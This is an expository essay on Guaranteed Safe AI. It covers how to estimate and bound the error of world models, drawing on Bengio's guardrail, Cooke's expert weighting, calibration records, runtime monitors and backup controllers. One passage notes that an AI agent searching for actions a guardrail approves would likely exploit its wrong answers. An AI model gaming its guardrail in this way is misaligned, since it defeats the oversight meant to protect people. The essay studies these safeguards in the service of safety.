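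The Bayesian approach also assumes that every future event obeys a causal mechanism that has already operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics, but drivers may change their behaviour around self-driving cars. The unchanging mechanism would then have to be how people learn, which is much harder to infer than how they drive now.

### Errors in the approximate posterior

No computer can calculate the exact posterior over so many theories, so Bengio's proposals use neural networks to approximate it. The approximation adds error even when the true theory is on the list and the prior is sensible. Developers can reduce this error with more computing power, without collecting more data, which is one attraction of the approach.

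In his 2024 proposal, Bengio distinguished three kinds of mistake. The network may give slightly wrong probabilities to the right hypotheses, which developers can estimate from its training errors and correct with a margin. It may give probability to hypotheses that the data rule out, which mostly makes the guardrail too cautious. The serious mistake is to omit a plausible hypothesis, because that hypothesis may be the one that predicts harm.

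Sampling from the network is a poor way to find such gaps. If the network gives a missing hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Bengio proposed a separate, more exploratory generator of hypotheses, and he wanted the network to consider every theory in the scientific literature. If that worked, the system would miss only theories that people had missed too, which would be a substantial improvement on a network with unknown gaps. It still would not help with a hazard nobody has described.

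Researchers can measure the approximation error directly when a slower method gives a trustworthy answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer hidden quantities in standard statistical models. They compared the networks' answers with samples from established methods of Bayesian computation. The two were often close, including on some data unlike the training data. This is encouraging evidence that networks can learn Bayesian inference, but the problems were small enough for the slower method to solve, and no such method exists for a posterior over every statement about the world.

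For Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face in use, and leave the size of the remaining error to future work. They recommend a safety margin as large as that error. With that margin, if the risk limit is 1 in 10,000 and the network's estimates can be off by 1 in 1,000, the guardrail cannot approve any action, even one whose risk the network estimates as zero.

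The 2026 paper assumes convergence only on average over questions, so a small share of answers may remain badly wrong. An AI agent that searches for actions the guardrail accepts is likely to find those answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues asked in 2024 how to stop an agent from learning such loopholes, and the 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial questions.

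## Expert judgement, audits and the record of past models

People can estimate the probability that a world model is wrong when data cannot supply it. For example, the auditors in ARIA's workflow could say how likely a model they accepted is to be wrong.

Suppose three auditors approve the model of the chemical tank, and the plant manager asks each for that probability. They answer 0.1%, 2% and 10%. The average is about 4%, but most of it comes from the third auditor, who may be more perceptive than the others or just more nervous. The auditors may also have answered different questions, if one counted every error and another counted only errors that would overheat the tank. *Structured elicitation* procedures make the question precise, and some also test whose probabilities are reliable.

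### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke developed one such procedure, the Classical Model, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Risk analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

The analyst first rephrases the question so that an experiment could, in principle, answer it. "Is the model wrong?" becomes "If the plant ran 10,000 batches, how many would warm by more than 3 degrees a minute?" The analyst also collects test questions from the same field whose answers the experts do not know. For one test question in a study of food-borne illness, experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200.

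For every question, each expert gives three figures: one they expect the true answer to have a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These figures divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to 20 test questions should fall into the bins about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

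The accuracy score measures how well the counts fit. It is the p-value of a statistical test, roughly the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would do at least this badly (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). Counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 score 1. An expert whose ranges are too narrow might get 4, 6, 6 and 4, which scores about 0.006.

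A second score, the information score, rewards experts for narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even with twice the accurate expert's information score, the overconfident expert gets only about 1% of the total weight. The analyst also drops experts below a minimum accuracy score, chosen to make the combined forecast score best on the test questions. The final answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

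The manager still has to turn this distribution into a single probability. Suppose the experts' combined answer for the chemical tank has a middle figure of 2 fast batches in 10,000 and a high figure of 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The chance of a fast batch is then well above 2 in 10,000, because the experts give a 5% chance to a rate above 3%, and this alone contributes at least 0.05 × 0.03, or 15 in 10,000. The total depends mostly on the distribution above the high figure, where the method collects no further estimates from the experts.

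### How well the method works

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 professional studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered test questions about 580 quantities. The accuracy test rejected about three quarters of the experts, but would have rejected only about 5% if all their probabilities had been right.

That figure may be partly unfair to the experts. The test assumes the questions are independent, but they often share a cause, as when several concern the same indicator in different regions, so one surprise can put many answers in the wrong bin. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts. The dependence in real studies is probably less extreme. In three that Calleo analysed, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. With that much dependence, the test would reject roughly a fifth of calibrated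 experts, so most of the overconfidence Cooke and colleagues found is likely to be real.

They also tested whether the weights help by setting them on about 80% of each study's test questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighted forecasts beat a plain average of the experts' distributions in 42 of the 49 studies. They did better because their ranges were narrower, though their average accuracy score was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54).

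In an older comparison, Cooke's method outperformed equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that performance was scored with the same formula the method uses to set its weights, which may have favoured it. The newer test uses separate questions but keeps the formula, so the objection still partly applies. Comparing the errors in the forecasts' middle values avoids the formula, but this comparison tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's method. Most of the method's advantage came from combining the experts' whole distributions, since doing so with equal weights already reduced the errors by a factor of 1.46.

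The best evidence that experts really differ comes from a test in which Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average accuracy would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. A manager who chooses auditors by their record is therefore likely to do better than one who treats them all alike.

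Identifying the best auditors is harder. A perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any accuracy score between 0 and 1, so two such experts could score 0.1 and 0.9 and receive very different weights. In a 2018 ice-sheet study that used 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of them. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all of the weight for some sets and none for others.

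### Why 10% can be checked and 1 in 10,000 cannot

An expert is *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A hundred such judgements make a reasonable test. If 30 of the events happen instead of about 10, the expert's probabilities are too low.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites work by Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten test questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

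A hundred judgements are too few to test a stated chance of 1 in 10,000, because very likely none of the events will happen even if the true rate is ten times higher. At the stated rate, an analyst would need 100,000 judgements to expect ten events. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than stated would take about 30,000 judgements, with none of the events happening. An auditor who reviewed 20 world models a year, making one such judgement about each, would need 1,500 years to collect that many.

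Pooling many experts does not solve the problem. The 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' collection gave very roughly 6,000 answers. If these had been independent claims, each with a stated 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and all had been true, they would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 2,000. But the members of a panel answer the same questions, so the collection contains only 580 separate facts, enough for a limit of about 1 in 200. Even this limit is optimistic, because it treats the questions as independent. In Calleo's model, when every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions provides no more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

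Analysts can reach small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. An expert might give a 10% chance that the supplier changes the recipe this year, a 10% chance that the new recipe warms too fast, and a 1% chance that the laboratory fails to notice. The product is 1 in 10,000, and records of suppliers, recipes and laboratory tests could help to check each factor. This is a sensible way to question an auditor about a known hazard, but it gives the probability of only one route to failure. For the total probability of failure to be that low, the auditor would also need to be about 99.99% sure that the list of routes has no important omissions, and nobody can check that judgement by counting.

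### Confidence in well-understood models

Physicists have understated their measurement errors even though their field has very good models, which might otherwise be a reason to trust auditors more. They measure physical constants with great care and report how far off they might be. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared published error bars with other or later values, using ranges that should have missed the accepted value 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed. In seven other sets of measurements, the miss rate ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was off by about three times its reported standard error.

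*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) extended the comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve, about 6 pairs in 10 million would disagree by more than five standard uncertainties. The actual share was 7.8% for fundamental constants, 2.4% in particle physics and 2.0% in medicine.

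These data allow a rough test of a claimed probability of "1 in 10,000". Under a bell curve, two measurements should differ by more than 3.9 standard uncertainties that often. Bailey's counts put the real rate for fundamental constants between 8% and 14%, around a thousand times as high. The best group in the collection was six national laboratories that compare standards of length, mass and similar quantities. Decades of practice and constant comparison with other laboratories had made the problem much smaller for them, but the curve Bailey fitted to their results still gives about 15 in 10,000.

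Some of the causes were things nobody would have put in a model. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, physicists did not know that electric trains were disturbing their measurements of a particle's mass, because current leaked from the railway lines and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Bailey thinks this was an ordinary mistake.

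Experts can be well calibrated when they get enough practice. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give the example of weather forecasters, who forecast many similar events and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast energy use did much worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 official US projections of 1990 energy demand, made between 1983 and 1987. The later projections were more accurate but had narrower ranges, so their errors were just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. A world model for a power grid depends on similar forecasts.

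Shlyakhter proposed correcting for such a record by treating the stated uncertainty as too small by an unknown factor. On his curve for physical measurements, about 25% of true values lie more than two standard deviations from the estimate, compared with 5% under a bell curve. For energy and population forecasts, almost half do. An auditor could widen a model's ranges in this way, which would be clearly better than taking them at face value. But the correction uses average errors from other fields, so someone has to decide which field the new model resembles.

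### How formally verified systems have failed

Wrong measurements are only indirect evidence about the models that proofs rely on. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined such models directly. A distributed system is a group of computers that together provide one service, such as storing data. The study reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users.

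José Miguel Faria (2017) pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, and had found none. All 16 bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code, in the specifications, the verification tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system.

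MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives an example of a doubtful specification. A computer may send a request twice because the first reply got lost. If the specification doesn't state whether the service should carry out the request once or twice, it permits both. For the water tank, carrying out "close the valve" twice is harmless, but carrying out "add 1 unit of water" twice is not.

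The study supports relying on proofs, but not on their assumptions unless those are checked separately. It also suggests that auditors should look at the small part of the code that the proofs took for granted. The faulty assumptions concerned this part, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Hardware can violate an assumption that no software test would check. Nearly every proof about a program assumes that memory keeps what the program writes to it. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google used it to take control of a computer by running an ordinary program on it.

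None of this evidence gives an error rate for a new world model. A determined search found sixteen bugs in three systems, but that count does not convert into a probability that the next system has one. The three systems were also research projects, while a power company might test its software for years. An auditor would estimate the chance that a basic assumption fails at 85% from the Rowhammer figure, a few percent from Bailey's figures, and less than 1% from the retraction rates that Ord and colleagues cite. The estimate therefore depends mainly on which comparison the auditor chooses.

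The records all indicate that 1 in 10,000 would be far too low a starting probability for a serious error in a new, carefully audited model. A few percent is reasonable, though that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Engineers can lower it by testing the particular model. They can also argue that most errors would do little harm, as with a bug that only stops a server.

### AI systems as auditors

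An AI system can review far more models than a person can, so it could build the long record that human auditors lack. AI systems are also becoming good forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, compared language models with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute used a version of the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

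Even a tie between the best model and the superforecasters would be little evidence that either estimates small probabilities well, because a forecaster could understate every rare risk a hundredfold and still rank near the top. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster gives it 1 in 10,000. On average, this mistake adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the forecaster's Brier score. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model was 200 times as large.

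A more useful test would be to hide known errors in world models and count how many an AI reviewer finds. Without such a count, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a model is correct. In Schwoebel and colleagues' experiment, for example, automatic checks passed faulty programs written by a weaker language model.

Suppose 10% of new models contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 90% of these and never rejects a sound model. A model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of containing a serious error. If it also passes a second reviewer who is equally good and misses errors independently, the chance falls to about 0.11%. In theory, four such reviewers would bring it below 1 in 10,000.

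That calculation fails if the reviewers overlook the same things. If the second reviewer catches only half of the serious errors the first one misses, the chance that one remains after both approve the model is 0.55%. If all the reviewers miss the same 1% of serious errors, the chance stays above 0.1% however many of them approve the model.

Language models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Using a rival company's AI system as the reviewer is therefore sensible, but it may help less than it seems to.

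Audits are more likely to miss errors when one AI system writes the world model and a similar one reviews it. If both learned from the same textbooks that a certain valve never corrodes, the first will leave corrosion out and the second won't notice the omission. Deliberately planted errors can measure this gap only if the person who plants them thinks of corrosion. Human auditors share textbooks too, but a maintenance worker who has replaced a corroded valve knows something that neither AI system has read. Measurements from the plant also don't depend on what the reviewers believe.

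### A bet on a lock

Betting is another way to get a probability from people, and it gives them a reason to be honest. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) proposed building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, predicted that nobody would try to build the lock, or that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that someone would pick it. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1. Omohundro replied that he did not bet, and that he had said only that such projects should happen. Another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, putting up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

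Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that it resists mechanical picking, and has made at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and they may study the design in advance. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

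The lock is a good test of a world model because a lock-picker can try anything physically possible, including things the proof left out. One commenter asked whether using a specially built device that worked in a surprising way would count as picking. Another answered that defining "picking" was a large part of the problem, and that an arbiter should decide afterwards whether the proof had used an adequate definition. The two sides agreed on an arbiter.

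Leaving the charity outcome aside, odds of 10 to 1 break even at a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. The bet therefore shows that one side puts the chance of success above 9% and the other puts it below, but not by how much, and friends may also bet for pleasure. The bet doesn't isolate model error either, because Hatfield-Dodds collects even if nobody builds the lock. He also offered to discuss a bet that would apply only if someone registered an attempt, which would have come closer to testing whether a proof about a physical object holds in practice.

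Bets become impractical at probabilities as low as a safety limit requires. An engineer who believes that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year should be willing to risk almost $10,000 to win $1. But even if the belief is sincere, the engineer would earn more by keeping the money in a savings account for the year.

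## Detecting model error during operation

A single bet on a world model gives little evidence about whether the model is right, but an AI system that runs for months keeps producing more. GS AI proposals use this evidence to limit the damage a wrong model can do. If the runtime monitor detects that observations no longer fit the world model, it raises an alarm and a simpler, more trusted backup controller takes over. Developers can also limit how long the system runs between verifications.

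Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup because switching a system off is not always safe, such as when it is controlling a moving car. In their driving example, the backup has fewer safety rules to satisfy and its own world model, which assumes less about the road. The monitor checks whether the main model's assumptions still hold, and the backup acts before they fail. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's monitors to track the quantities that the safety proof relies on, which for the chemical tank means the warming rate.

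### Monitoring a set of models

If a world model states which outcomes are possible, the monitor only has to check whether the observed outcome is one of them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a monitor that checks whether the model allows a robot's new sensor readings, given the previous ones. The proof about the chemical tank covers warming rates of up to 3 degrees a minute, so if the temperature rises from 30 to 34 degrees in a minute, no model in the set allows it and the monitor raises the alarm.

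With a perfect thermometer, this monitor never gives a false alarm while the true behaviour stays inside the set. If each reading can be off by half a degree, two readings a minute apart can differ by 4 degrees when the chemical warmed by only 3, so the monitor has to tolerate a difference of 4. A contaminated batch that warms by 4 degrees a minute might then not trigger the alarm for three minutes. If the contaminant starts to react at 40 degrees, the tank passes its limit of 50 after two and a half minutes, possibly before the alarm goes off.

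*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that a backup can correct the problem only if the actions that led to the alarm had no permanent physical effect. A program can discard a bad command before it reaches the cooler, but it cannot undo two minutes of heating. This is a good reason to check actions before the system takes them.

### The black-box simplex design

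ARIA's first thesis cites a design that does this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, adapted it from an older design called Simplex, in which engineers had to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe. The newer design needs no proof about either controller. In the chemical tank, it would repeat these steps every minute:

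1. The main controller proposes an action, such as leaving the cooler off for another minute.
2. The backup controller adds a way to recover afterwards, such as switching the cooler on and leaving it on.
3. A decision module uses the world model to check that the whole plan stays safe indefinitely, whatever disturbances the model allows. If it does, the module stores the plan in place of the old one. If it does not, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
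4. The system carries out the next action in the stored plan.

At 37 degrees, the chemical could gain 3 degrees while the controller waits and 9 more before the cooler starts. It would reach 49 at most, so the module approves the plan. At 39 degrees, it could reach 51, so the module rejects the plan and follows the one it stored a minute earlier, whose next action is to switch on the cooler.

The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it stays safe however badly the two controllers behave. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, with neural networks as the backup. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming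 no closer than 1,500.5 feet to each other.

These results are good evidence that the design copes with faulty controllers, but they don't show what happens when the model is wrong, because the simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations that the decision module used. Mehmood and colleagues say that the method assumes an accurate model, which they consider reasonable because ordinary control theory makes the same assumption. In the contaminated batch, the module would still approve waiting at 37 degrees, and the chemical would be at 53 when the cooler started. The 15-aircraft result also shows that the design can leave little margin for error. A model error of one foot could have broken the 1,500-foot limit, although the aircraft would still have been far from the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

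Engineers can design the check to tolerate some model error. In a study of seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for small disturbances to every position and velocity at each step, and the check still took only about 2 milliseconds. Someone has to choose the size of those disturbances, which is the same problem as choosing how wide a set of models should be.

ARIA's version requires only that the backup be "very likely" to recover. Suppose each stored plan has a chance r of failing. Harm requires at least one of these plans to fail, so the risk adds up over the steps just as model error does. For a system that acts once a second, r would again have to be about one in a billion to meet a daily limit of 1 in 10,000, and the estimate of r also comes from the world model.

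### An alarm with a known error rate

Errors are harder to detect in a model that gives probabilities. One unlikely observation does not contradict such a model, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over time.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets it all on every observation, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. The gambler has a rival theory, and divides the money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities that the rival gives them. After n observations, the gambler has

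M = q(x₁)/p(x₁) × q(x₂)/p(x₂) × … × q(xₙ)/p(xₙ)

where p(x) is the probability of an observation under the model and q(x) is its probability under the rival. If the model is right, the bets are fair and M stays at 1 on average. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A monitor that raises the alarm when M reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs. This number is computed from the model's own probabilities alone, without a prior or expert judgment.

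Suppose the model predicts an anomaly, such as a pressure spike, in 1% of readings, and the true rate is 3%. If the gambler bets on 3%, each anomaly triples the money and each normal reading reduces it by about 2%. The logarithm of M then rises by an average of

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per reading. To reach ln(1,000), or about 6.9, takes about 525 readings on average. By then there have been about 16 anomalies instead of the expected 5.

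No other test could be much faster. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that any test with a false-alarm limit of α needs, on average, at least ln(1/α) divided by the relative entropy. The relative entropy here is 0.0132, so the minimum is 525 readings. The gambler's test takes about 30 more because M usually overshoots 1,000 at the last anomaly. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm would still leave a minimum of about 230 readings.

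The minimum depends strongly on the size of the error. For a model that predicts anomalies in 1% of readings and a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000:

| True anomaly rate | Average readings before the alarm | Anomalies beyond those the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 4 |
| 3% | 525 | 10 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 1.5% | 6,300 | 32 |

The last column shows that small errors can do more damage than large ones before anyone notices them. If 1 anomaly in 1,000 causes irreversible harm, an error that raises the anomaly rate to 3% adds about a 1% chance of harm before the alarm, which is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. These figures are averages, and with a true rate of 3%, the alarm takes more than 1,000 readings about one time in ten.

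The gambler also has to bet on the right kind of error. A gambler who bets on 3% loses money on average if the true rate is below about 1.8%, and may never raise the alarm. Splitting the first dollar between several rivals largely solves this. With half on 3% and half on 1.5%, the monitor can detect either rate, and the average wait when the true rate is 3% grows only from 525 readings to about 580. The monitor still detects only errors that resemble one of the rivals.

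For the valve on the water tank, no choice of rivals would raise the alarm in time. Suppose the valve really sticks once in 1,000 attempts, rather than once in 100,000 as the model predicts. A gambler who bets on the true rate multiplies the money by about 100 when the valve sticks, so it would take a second failure to raise the alarm. But the valve sticks permanently the first time, and the tank floods. Lowering the threshold to 50 would raise the alarm at the first failure, which is still too late.

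Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, and by the time the robot sees the obstacle it may not be able to stop.

Operators can gain time by monitoring the causes of an error before its effects appear. A valve may open more slowly for weeks before it sticks, so operators can track how long it takes to open. A laboratory can test each delivery of the chemical before anyone heats it. Operators will only set up these checks if somebody has already thought of corrosion or contamination.

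### What a silent monitor leaves uncertain

The false-alarm limit α bounds the probability of an alarm if the model is right. Operators would rather know the probability that the model is wrong if there has been no alarm. That probability can't be calculated from α alone, and confidence levels have the same limitation.

A monitor improves the bound on risk in a different way. Let m be the probability that a wrong model leads to harm in spite of the monitor and the backup, and let b be the probability that the backup causes harm after a false alarm. Then

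P(harm) ≤ p + P(model wrong) × m + α × b

Without a monitor, a cautious engineer has to set m to 1. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the safeguards prevent harm in 90% of those cases, the middle term falls from 1% to 0.1%. This is a large improvement from a program that may be inexpensive. To bring the middle term below 0.01%, the safeguards would have to work in more than 99% of those cases.

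Nobody can calculate m from α, because m depends on which errors are likely. Some errors produce no evidence until they do harm. If the delivery robot learned its model in the main corridor, its predictions there would be accurate for months, and the monitor would raise no alarm until the robot took the shortcut with the forklifts. A long period without alarms is therefore evidence of the model's accuracy mainly in the conditions the system has already met.

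The backup can also fail, because its safety depends on its own model, which may share an error with the main one. In the contaminated batch, even an instant alarm does not help if the backup is the same cooler, which is too weak to stop the warming. A self-driving car's backup might be to pull over, which is safe only if nobody is standing at the roadside. Basing the backup on weaker assumptions makes such errors less likely, but engineers still need to assign a credence to those assumptions.

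Limiting the deployment period helps with errors that grow slowly, such as corrosion, because engineers inspect the valve before they renew the permission to run. But a week of hourly readings gives only 168 observations, so most weeks would end without an alarm even at the 3% rate. The monitor should therefore carry M over from one period to the next, which Ville's inequality allows because it has no time limit. Resetting M to 1 every week would discard the earlier evidence and add a new chance of a false alarm each time.

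### Adjusting the safety margin to the observed error

A monitor could make a robot gradually more cautious as its model's errors grow, rather than wait for a threshold and then hand over control. John Cao and Somil Bansal of Stanford University tested this gradual approach in *When World Models Lie* (September 2026).

The robots use a learned world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. After each step, the program measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted list and the one it computes from the new image. It keeps a margin that should exceed this error on about 80% of steps, widening it after a large error and narrowing it after a small one. Before each action, the program searches for the least safe state within that margin of the predicted state. If that state scores below a safety threshold, a cautious control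 policy takes over.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in any of the model's 1,500 training runs. The observed error rose at once, and the car steered away from an obstacle that it hit under the rival methods. One rival method measures disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty, but in the slippery zone the predictors agreed and were all wrong. Another compares the model's safety scores with later scores from the same model, and it did not detect the problem for several steps. Cao and Bansal make a strong case for measuring error against observations, since a model can be wrong even when its outputs are consistent with each other.

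Another experiment used a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four methods under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. In the ordinary condition, all the methods rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and the ensemble did well, but the other two rarely helped. When the model received images ten steps late, the best of the other methods rescued half as many throws as the new method. With only 20 failed throws per condition, even rescuing all of them would only show that a method fails less than about 14% of the time.

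Cao and Bansal tested the methods on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, the ensemble method had the fewest accidents, but its caution often made it stall. The new method had somewhat more accidents but finished the task most often.

The paper's theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the margin, but the bound is far too loose to serve as a safety limit. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the margin is at most 0.45 + 17/N, where N is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this is about 56%. The theorem does not limit which steps those are, so they could include the ones just before an accident. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being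 true when the cautious policy takes over. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### Simple guards with their own models

The car had time to react because it reached the slippery zone before the obstacle. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) looks for protection that depends less on the learned model. It starts from traditional safety engineering, which requires developers to understand almost completely how a system works and what could go wrong. On this view, nobody can assure the accuracy of a model that a neural network builds from camera images, because the network's workings are opaque and tests can cover only a small fraction of the images it might receive.

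A guard is therefore only as reliable as the model it uses. Even a simple, thoroughly verified program that checks a car's planned manoeuvres will approve driving into a pedestrian if it relies on the learned model and that model has missed the pedestrian. The decision module in the black-box simplex design has this weakness whenever its model is learned.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose guards that use a separate, much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs a radar and the equations for how quickly a car can stop. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But such a guard is crude, and may brake hard for a cardboard box, cause a rear-end collision, or do nothing about a danger from the side.

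They suggest adding a middle layer with a different learned model to reduce harsh interventions. It might detect the box early as an unknown object and change lanes before the brakes are needed. Nobody can assure this layer either, but it only has to make emergencies rarer. They acknowledge that it is hard to show how much a second, different system helps in any particular case.

For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reversing how perception works, so that the world model predicts what the sensors should report next and the system corrects the model to reduce its prediction errors. A large error would count as a surprise and trigger slower, more careful reasoning. Every sensor reading would then test the model, as it does in Cao and Bansal's program. Bloomfield and Rushby offer this as a possible route to an assured model and give no error rate for it.

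The simple guard is the most convincing of these ideas for GS AI because its model is small enough for people to test thoroughly. It works where harm has a simple physical form, such as a collision or a high temperature. No simple sensor can detect a manipulative message or a dangerous drug design, so a guard against those would need a model about as complicated as the one it was meant to replace.

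### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Developers who had really proved that a tank is safe would not need a program to watch for signs that the proof was wrong.

A system with a proven guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee is conditional. The proof establishes that the tank stays below 50 degrees if the chemical never warms by more than 3 degrees a minute, and the monitor checks whether the chemical stays within that rate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that engineers do most of the proof in advance, and that measurements during operation supply the parts that connect it to reality, which nobody could have proved beforehand.

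This answers the objection as a point of logic, but Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of how people describe the proposals is stronger. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. Another commenter, who works on GS AI, thought of it as several imperfect layers of protection and conceded that this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name. ARIA's current language is more modest. In the second programme thesis, Ammann describes monitoring as defence in depth, meaning one layer of protection among several.

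For some applications, Ammann also wants the main controller, the monitor and the backup certified together as one system. Such a proof can cover errors in the main model. Suppose a batch of the chemical starts at 20 degrees, an accurate thermometer reports every minute, and the backup is a cold-water valve that stops the reaction within a minute of an alarm. A batch that warms steadily by more than 3 degrees a minute triggers the alarm in its first minute, so the tank stays below 50 degrees at any steady rate under 15 degrees a minute. The main proof alone covers rates only up to 3 degrees a minute. But the combined proof also needs a model, which here assumes a steady rate. A batch that warms normally to 48 degrees and then speeds up to 4 degrees a minute can pass 50 before the next reading, and an engineer still has to judge how likely that is.
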